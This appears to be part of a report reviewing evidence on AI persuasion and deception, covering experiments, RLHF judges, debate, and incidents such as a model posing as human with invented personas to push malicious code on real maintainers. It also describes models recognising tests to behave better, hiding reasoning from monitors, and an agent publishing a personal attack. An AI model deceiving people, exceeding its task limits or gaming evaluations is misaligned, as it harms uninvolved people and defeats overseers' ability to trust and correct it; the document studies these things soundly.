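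The individual cues also gave mixed results. When a conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, the participant was less likely to adopt the model's view or act on it. Maligning, and making people doubt their surroundings, were associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to guilt mainly when a participant is already resisting, in which case guilt would correlate with failure even if it had no effect. Testing whether the cues themselves change beliefs or actions would require assigning them at random.

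It is also unclear how much of the goal-only model's success came from manipulation, since about 91% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds in response to an honest argument. A developer who counts only manipulative phrases could therefore miss a model that strongly influences people without them.

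A smaller randomized experiment had similar results. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Those who consulted an assistant with a hidden objective moved towards the harmful option more often than those who consulted a neutral one. Also giving the assistant a set of psychological tactics made little further difference, so the hidden objective seems to have mattered more than the tactics.

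### Judges who know less than the model

A model can mislead people without having a covert goal if it knows more than they do and they reward it for sounding right. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training models on human feedback makes them better at misleading people. Judges had three to ten minutes to assess answers to questions about long passages, or computer programs written to solve a set problem. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and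 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, the trained models sometimes invented evidence or chose it selectively, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks a judge would try.

In the same year, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges were right 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without help. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several drafts of an argument and pick the one that a judge model preferred. This made the judges more accurate.

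Persuasive skill therefore misled judges in Wen's experiment and helped them in Khan's. The most important difference is probably that Khan's judges heard an opponent who had the same information and a reason to expose mistakes. They could also see which quotations came from the story, while Wen's judges had only the answer and a few minutes. Debate protects judges less if both sides share an error, or if a flaw is too technical for the judge to follow even after someone points it out.

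Later work has mostly strengthened both findings. In the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, a single model arguing for wrong answers caused about 15 extra errors per 100 questions. In the contests with expert persuaders, participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing from one. These judges already had opinions about the subject, unlike Khan's readers, who were judging an unfamiliar story.

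By 2026 many of the judges were AI models, with companies using one model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

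Like Wen's judges, a monitor that reads this reasoning sees only what the other model has written. But the models in the omission tests were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures for how often they leave things out without being told to.

### When the person has the secret

The institute has also tested whether AI systems can get people to reveal secrets. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if their partner was an AI. She reports that AI systems are superhuman at extracting these secrets.

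This is closer to the gatekeeper's situation than most persuasion experiments are, because the participants had something to protect and a reason to refuse, and chatting freely was the wrong thing to do. The important difference is that a gatekeeper in the AI-box game knows the other party is a machine, whereas these participants had to work that out. Someone who gave up the secret may have mistaken the AI for a person, or may have known it was an AI and let the secret slip anyway. Only the second would count as persuading a gatekeeper. To separate the two, researchers could tell half the participants that their partner was an AI and compare how often each half kept the secret.

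### Language models in place of people

Gausen lists several ways to test for manipulation, roughly in order of cost. The cheapest is to check whether a model refuses a request to manipulate someone. Next come automated conversations with a simulated user, attacks by expert testers, and analysis of chat logs from real use. Randomized experiments with people cost the most. The two cheapest methods are the most common because a developer can repeat them for every new version of a model.

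Most researchers also believe that a simulated persuadee cannot be harmed, so the model can use threats and lies that no ethics committee would allow with people. *DarkBench*, *OpenDeception* and other public test sets use no human participants.

The weakness of these tests is that the success of manipulation depends on who the other person is, what they already thought and how long the two have been talking. MakeMePay could show that one model would hand money to another, but people might be much more or much less suspicious. In one persuasion game, o3 failed against a strictly rational program but did well against people, which shows that artificial targets can also make a model look less persuasive than it is.

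Simulated users can distort measurements of how often a model tries to manipulate, as well as how often it succeeds. When Akbulut and colleagues generated extra conversations with a language model in the participant's place, manipulative cues became more frequent in both AI conditions. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants converse differently. Perhaps a simulated participant argues at length where a paid participant types "ok", which gives the model more arguments to counter, though the study did not test this. A developer who relied on the simulated rate would overestimate how much manipulation people encounter. The simulation could still help compare two versions of a model if it inflated both rates equally.

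Some tests use only AI players in games that reward lying. *SocialGym* (2026) has 22 games, including four bluffing games and six in which players have hidden roles and must identify their allies and enemies by talking. A program can determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounded deceptive. *QUACK* (2026) puts AI agents in a game similar to *Among Us*, where hidden impostors try to avoid discovery, and checks their statements against what they perceived and did. *QUACK* acknowledges that a tool for measuring how easily others catch a lie could also help someone make lies harder to catch.

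*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reduces such a game to one decision. The model reads a prepared transcript in which it secretly leads the fascist side in a game based on *Secret Hitler*, and the other players are demanding to know its allegiance. Lying is against the rules, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who does it. The model can tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. Because every model reads the same transcript, researchers can compare the models directly.

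Lying in a game like this is weak evidence of a dishonest character, just as bluffing in poker is. The rule against lying makes *The Secret Agenda* somewhat more revealing than an ordinary bluffing game, but the aim is still to win. The test also has no listener whose belief could change, so it shows only whether the model will lie, not whether anyone would believe it.

### Limits on harming participants

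The greatest worry about manipulation is that people could lose their savings, health or safety, and researchers cannot ethically cause such losses to test how easily a model could. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind oversaw the work. At the end, every participant watched a video explaining the deception and had to complete a quiz to show they had understood it.

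These precautions changed what the experiment could measure. Participants risked a few dollars at most. They had to stay in the browser window so that they could not look up the invented groups, which removed an obvious defence against fraud. The model argued for the steady fund in some conversations and the risky fund in others, so in some of its successes it persuaded people to be careful.

Small experimental losses can't be scaled up to large ones. People may think much harder about their life savings than about a $1 bonus. But a real manipulator can spend months on one person and choose someone lonely or frightened. The study could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. The researchers list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts that still need testing.

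Another experiment, led by Hannah Kirk and also described by Gausen, has begun to study companionship. In it, 3,500 people talked to AI systems for a month. The researchers used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, rather than written instructions to make the models more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over the month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. They were most attached to models with a moderate tendency to seek a relationship. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

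The companionship experiment did not measure manipulation directly, because nobody had to be persuaded of anything. But it shows that a month of contact can create an attachment that a ten-minute chat would not reveal. The AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). But an experiment in which a model builds such an attachment and then exploits it would be very hard to justify.

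### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it, an assumption that has become harder to defend. In one of the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted that a scenario was probably fictional.

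A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on it by having an investigator with access to a model's internal activity review transcripts of its behavioural audits. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how clearly awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

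A small experiment on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a programming task that tempts it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, which suggests that it had improved more at avoiding recognizable traps than at being honest. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the conclusions very tentative.

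The same effect could seriously distort a manipulation test, although neither of these results concerns manipulation. Suppose a model manipulates people in 20% of the conversations it classifies as real and 4% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 96% of tests, a developer will measure a rate of 0.96 × 4% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 4.6%, which is less than a quarter of the rate for real users. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

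Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. By the same reasoning, a model that manipulates a participant because it mistakes them for a simulated user has still shown that a mistaken assumption can lead it to manipulate someone.

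It is somewhat easier to test how well a model can manipulate than how often it will, because the experimenter can tell it to try. But a model that recognized the test might still hold back. To check for this, experimenters can run the same conversation with and without a line that reveals the test, as peralice did, or compare the model's behavior in the test with its behavior toward ordinary users. Recruiting real participants may also help, since their short, careless replies are harder to mistake for a simulation, but a covert goal in the model's instructions could still reveal the test.

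## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In July 2026 a language model tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a study and could refuse. This is probably the closest case so far to an AI facing a real gatekeeper, although the model was trying to get its code approved, not to be released itself, and it hid that it was a machine.

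### The maintainer

In a cybersecurity exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. The model tried to solve the exercise within the rules and failed. It then decided that it could get in through an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project belonged to people unconnected to the exercise, and a maintainer decided which changes to accept.

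Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code and wrote to the maintainers posing as a human user. After an outside developer examined other code it had uploaded and warned the maintainers, the model invented another person to vouch for the change. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainers never accepted the change. According to *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's assessment, the model was still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

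Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". The conditions pushed the model towards deception, because its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution and nobody had told it to leave people on the internet alone. But the faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because the model also went out of bounds in some other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

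The incident is very strong evidence that a model can do this without being asked. Investigators at both AISI and Anthropic read the full record, including the model's written reasoning, and AISI is giving the independent evaluator METR access to conduct its own review. Few cases from outside the laboratory are documented nearly as well.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how often models behave this way. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 35%, but it is valid only if the runs were independent. They weren't, because one agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. All the runs also took place under unusually permissive conditions, and AISI declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

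A single refusal also shows little about how persuasive the model was, since it is compatible with almost any success rate. An outsider checked the code and raised the alarm, giving the maintainer help that the AI-box game forbids. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

### What the replays showed

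Both organisations later put models back into the recorded situation, with simulated internet responses, to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had understood that its target was a real person.

Anthropic found that signs that real people were involved affected Mythos 5 more before the attack began than after. When Anthropic restarted the model from early points in the run, it began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

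AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit its code. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own progress, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked every time. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

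Anthropic's 13% and AISI's 100% are both consistent with the idea of momentum, despite the gap between them. Anthropic's more effective edit came before the attack had begun, whereas AISI's came when the plan was ready. Anthropic also edited the model's own train of thought, while AISI edited the facts in a summary. A model may act on a concern that appears to be its own but not on the same concern presented as information. Under either explanation, proof that a maintainer was human would probably not have made the model give up.

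One of the model's bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. The model inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the errors of this sort that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing its task, but they lack the information about its training that could confirm this.

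To find out whether the case was a one-off, they also built 100 simulated exercises in which a model might attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The four other models did so in 1% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. When GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models held back, they mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm they might do.

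These percentages are hard to apply to the real world, because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was shown were fabricated. The newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 but also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the models have improved or have learnt to recognise such tests. AISI (2026) argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the problem matters beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

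### Another rejected contribution

Anthropic's review of misbehaviour by AI agents describes an autonomous agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This tactic relied on making refusal unpleasant and didn't require him to believe anything false.

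The published attack is good evidence that maintainers can face this sort of retaliation, but weaker evidence about what the agent would have done unasked. AISI had its model's instructions and a complete record of what the model did. Outsiders who meet an agent on the internet usually have neither, so they can't easily tell how much its owner asked for.

### The worker and the picture puzzle

In a well-known episode, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that an early version of GPT-4 had got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to check that a visitor is human. Before helping, the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see.

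Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, who were testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, did much of the work in this episode. They suggested TaskRabbit, and because the model couldn't operate a web browser, a researcher carried out its actions on the site. They also asked it to reason aloud, which is how they know that it had decided not to reveal what it was and to make up an excuse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined their account and concluded that the model had shown much less independence than the popular version implies, in which an AI hires a human and lies to him on its own initiative.

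GPT-4 seems to have made up the excuse itself. The episode therefore shows that a model in 2023 could tell a plausible lie when a stranger asked an awkward question, and that one stranger went along with it. It provides very little evidence about persuasion, because solving a puzzle for a customer was an ordinary job and the worker had no particular reason to refuse. The maintainer incident, three years later, involved far less human direction, because the model chose its own target and kept up the deception through many steps.

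### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose old posts OpenAI used in its ChangeMyView test. Posters there publicly award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the people who argued with the AI accounts did not know they were in an experiment.

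The researchers compared three ways of writing the comments. In one, a model saw only the post it was answering. In another, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

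According to Linch, the AI accounts performed at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, which used hired graders, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th. If users' persuasiveness followed a bell curve, the gap would be about 1.3 standard deviations. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests can underestimate what models can do. It may also come from the change of measure, because the graders gave their opinion of an argument, while the forum's posters decided whether to award a delta.

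The claimed effect has other weaknesses. The researchers randomly chose which version of the AI answered each post, but they did not assign the human commenters. Some human comments are jokes, questions or brief asides, while every AI comment was a full attempt to change the poster's mind. If only half the human comments were serious attempts, and only serious attempts win deltas, a sixfold advantage over all human comments would be threefold over the serious ones. Posters on this forum have also asked to hear the other side, which few people do elsewhere.

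Still, no paid experiment could have produced quite this evidence. The posters cared enough about their opinions to write them down for strangers, and the researchers had not paid them to talk. Some of them said publicly that they had changed their minds. The experiment is fairly good evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are talking to an AI, but it provides a poor estimate of how much better AI is than people at persuasion. The researchers never published it in a journal.

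Some of the AI accounts claimed identities that made their arguments more moving or harder to attack. Linch mentions a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. He was struck more by how easily the models lied than by the percentile. The researchers had partly prompted the lying by falsely telling the models that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics. They also said that they had reviewed each comment before posting it, so people let these false identities through.

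The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the project and announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

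The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that society needs to know what malicious users could do. But people on the forum had discussed painful subjects with what they took to be a fellow victim, and had no chance to refuse to take part. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because someone using AI to do serious harm would not ask for consent either. That is a fair point about the study's value as evidence, but it doesn't justify the experiment.

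### False identities for hire

People who mean harm have been using AI to impersonate others for several years. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations run by groups in Russia, China and Iran and a company in Israel. The operations had used its models to write comments and articles and to invent names and biographies for social media accounts. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of the operations.

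A year later Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented political personas for clients in several countries. Claude also decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, and nobody knows whether they changed anyone's opinion.

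In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video meeting with AI-generated fakes of the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee had the power to refuse the transfers but approved 15 of them, worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (roughly $25 million).

The Arup fraud is strong evidence that AI can help defeat a wary gatekeeper with a lot to lose. But human criminals planned it, and it depended on imitating familiar faces and voices, not on an AI's skill in argument. It therefore supports the concern about deception in the imitation tests more than the claim that a confined AI could argue its way out. The influence operations are good evidence that people use models to create false identities, but they provide little evidence that these identities persuade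 anyone.

### Why the effects look smaller outside

Tadepalli has found no sign of the widespread influence one might expect by now if AI can beat champion debaters, as the 2026 trials found. In October, Linch placed current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, on a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and holding an audience. He gives more weight to what he sees in the world than to the experiments. He also thinks the fundraising trial's result is overstated, because the donations were fractions of a pound and larger gifts may work differently.

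Simon, writing in September, considers attention the most important limit. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to get and keep the attention of people who would rather do something else. Tadepalli gives the same explanation.

An effect that is large in the laboratory can be tiny across a population if few people take part. Suppose a campaign shows a million people an invitation to chat with an AI, 1% of them open the chat, and a fifth of those stay to the end. If each of those 2,000 conversations moves the person by 13 points, as the best AI persuaders did in the trials, the average across the million is 0.026 points, and most of that would probably fade within months.

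Cheap text doesn't overcome this limit, because campaigns must still pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model would cost between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. With a million dollars, a campaign could persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That could decide a close election, but it is a much smaller advantage than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

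Simon adds that changing an opinion someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. A 2024 experiment that Linch cites is some evidence against taking this too far. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. People who believe in conspiracy theories are supposed to be among the hardest to persuade, although these participants too had agreed to a conversation.

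Trust may be a further obstacle. Participants in a study have some reason to assume that the researchers won't let anyone hurt them, and they lose little by accepting a doubtful claim. People have no such assurance when they deal with an unknown account on the internet. In the maintainer incident, the model easily got the maintainers to read what it sent, because reading strangers' contributions is part of their work. It failed because they didn't trust the code. The criminals who defrauded Arup overcame this obstacle by imitating the faces of people the employee already trusted.

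None of these limits refutes the argument about superhuman persuasion, which concerns systems far beyond those now in use.

### How much silence proves

Those who worry more reply that successful covert influence is hard to detect. The Zurich experiment supports this view. Its accounts argued for months on a forum full of practised debaters, and the moderators found out because the researchers told them. AISI discovered the maintainer incident only when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer. It is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

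The less likely covert AI persuasion is to be reported, the less reassuring the lack of reports should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such persuasion is widespread. If widespread persuasion would come to light 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 17% (0.2/1.2). If it would come to light only 10% of the time, their estimate should fall to about 47% (0.9/1.9).

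A persuasion technique that moved millions of voters by ten points would show up in polls and election results, and charities would quickly notice one that tripled their donations. The absence of such signs is reasonable evidence against a huge general effect today. It is very weak evidence against influence aimed at a few officials or lonely people, because they may never find out they were influenced and may be ashamed to report it if they do.

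Laboratory results could also understate how persuasive AI can be in some uses, because no properly run study would let a model pose as a rape victim to win an argument, though an unscrupulous operator could already do so. The gap between laboratory and field results does not settle how persuasive AI is in practice, because the same gap would appear if AI persuasion were weak or if its most effective uses were hidden.

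Counting more incidents would not show how often AI deceives or persuades people, because nobody knows how many conversations lie behind the cases that become public. Cause is equally hard to establish, since someone who argues with a false persona and then changes their vote might have changed it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic could at least publish how many accounts they searched alongside the operations they found, although they would still miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

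## How the two tests shaped ideas and rules about AI manipulation

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules about deception and persuasion by machines without knowing how common either is. Some of these rules cover machines that pass as human, as in Turing's game, and others cover machines that talk people into things, as in the confined-AI test. This resemblance doesn't show that the tests led to the rules, though, and only a few writers have drawn the connection.

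### A red flag for machines

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) starts from Turing's prediction that people would mistake computers for humans, and from the film *Ex Machina*. The film combines a kind of Turing test with an escape attempt, as the robot Ava tries to seem human enough to trick someone into helping her get out.

Walsh modelled his remedy on a law from the early days of motoring that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any motorised vehicle. Under his "Turing Red Flag law", designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent".

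Requiring only an announcement would let a chatbot give a one-line notice and then spend an hour in character as a student. The design requirement closes that loophole. Outside a laboratory, it would rule out the persona prompt that let GPT-4.5 beat real people in three-party games.

*The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) points out that Turing's game challenges the idea behind the law, because the game invites engineers to build machines that people mistake for humans. The paper also applies the law to driverless cars, which would need clear markings and might get their own lanes.

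The motoring law lasted about three decades, until the speed limit rose to 14 mph in 1896. Language models have become harder to tell from people as they have improved, whereas cars were always easy to recognize. The end of the motoring law is therefore weak support for the argument that such rules become pointless once people know the technology.

### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett, who had defended Turing's test as a test of thinking, came to see AI that could pass it as a threat. In May 2023 he called in *The Atlantic* for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for real people online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted it to be illegal to make them or pass them on, as it is with forged money.

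Dennett worried most about democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. He thought counterfeit people would let the most powerful companies and governments control everyone else's attention by playing on their fears and anxieties. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, Wadler (2023) reprinted part of the essay and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law.

A ban on AI passing as human would address only part of this worry, because a chatbot labelled as AI can still hold people's attention and play on their fears.

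An imitation experiment may have helped to prompt Dennett's essay. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* tentatively traces his unease to DigiDan, a project in which Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a language model on his writing and asked readers to pick out his real answers from the model's. Jones and Bergen, in turn, used Dennett's phrase to describe what a model that passes their test could become.

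### Duties to disclose

When Wadler asked his question, California already had a narrow law of this kind, in force since 2019. As the California State Assembly summarises it, nobody may use a bot to communicate online with a person in California under the following conditions:

- The user of the bot intends to mislead the person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
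- The deception serves to bring about a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Under the California law, someone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The law would probably not have covered the Zurich researchers' comments on Reddit, even if every reader had lived in California, because the comments weren't selling anything and didn't concern a particular election. It would also be a poor fit for the July 2026 maintainer incident, because no person had decided to mislead anyone.

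California added a law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take such a chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it isn't. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says the law also protects minors and people who express suicidal thoughts, and applies to anyone who offers the chatbot to users, not only its developer. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and operators must file annual reports from July 2027.

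New York regulated companion chatbots slightly before California, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as the first with protections specific to young people. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that a bill to amend California's law for children's safety passed another vote on 31 August 2026 and went to the state Senate.

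The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. For example, according to the law firm CMS, a customer service chatbot has to display a notice. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

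Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Mondaq (2026) reports that some systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. On 20 July, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the whole article. In its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

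| Rule | Who has to act | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's red flag law | Designers, and the system itself | Every interaction | A proposal |
| California's bot law | The person using the bot | Deceptive sales and election messages | In force |
| California's companion chatbot law | The operator | A reasonable person might think the chatbot human | Mostly in force |
| Article 50(1) of the AI Act | The provider | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | In force |

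Under Article 50(1), providers do not have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. If interrogators in an imitation test know that one of two witnesses is a machine and still choose it as the human, a provider can hardly argue that an unlabelled chatbot in the same style is obviously an AI.

Notices also have limits when a model acts on its own, because a label shown to the person running an AI agent doesn't reach the strangers the agent writes to. The maintainers in the July incident could have learned that they were dealing with an AI only from the model's messages, in which it claimed to be human.

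According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the EU's transparency duties are meant to reduce the risk of both deception and manipulation. They are better suited to preventing deception. If the AI that posed as a fellow victim on Reddit had been labeled, the users who confided in it would not have been deceived. But judging by the experiments with AI labels, the label would hardly have made the arguments less persuasive. Disclosing the intent to persuade might have done more, but Article 50(1) doesn't require that.

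### Persuasion as a dangerous capability

Companies have treated persuasion separately from disclosure, in the safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to how dangerous it appears in tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion among four categories of risk, beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded a model by the kind of human persuasion that the model could make almost free:

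- **Low:** a low-quality article
- **Medium:** typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically
- **Critical:** content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only at High or below.

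The Critical level comes close to Yudkowsky's claim about a transhuman AI, because a gatekeeper who opens the box acts against their own interest. But OpenAI explained the level in terms of controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy, not confined machines. It put a model's escape from its developer's computers under model autonomy. The gatekeeper's problem, an AI that persuades someone to let it out, was therefore split between two categories.

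OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025. A tracked risk now had to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021 on the same scale or at the same cost.
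5. The harm is immediate, or nothing feasible can remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The company said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed. Severity and speed are more likely than cost, since a manipulated election may kill nobody and opinions usually change over months. A model can hold a million conversations far more cheaply than canvassers can. But an election is hard to repeat, so one could argue that the harm has no feasible remedy.

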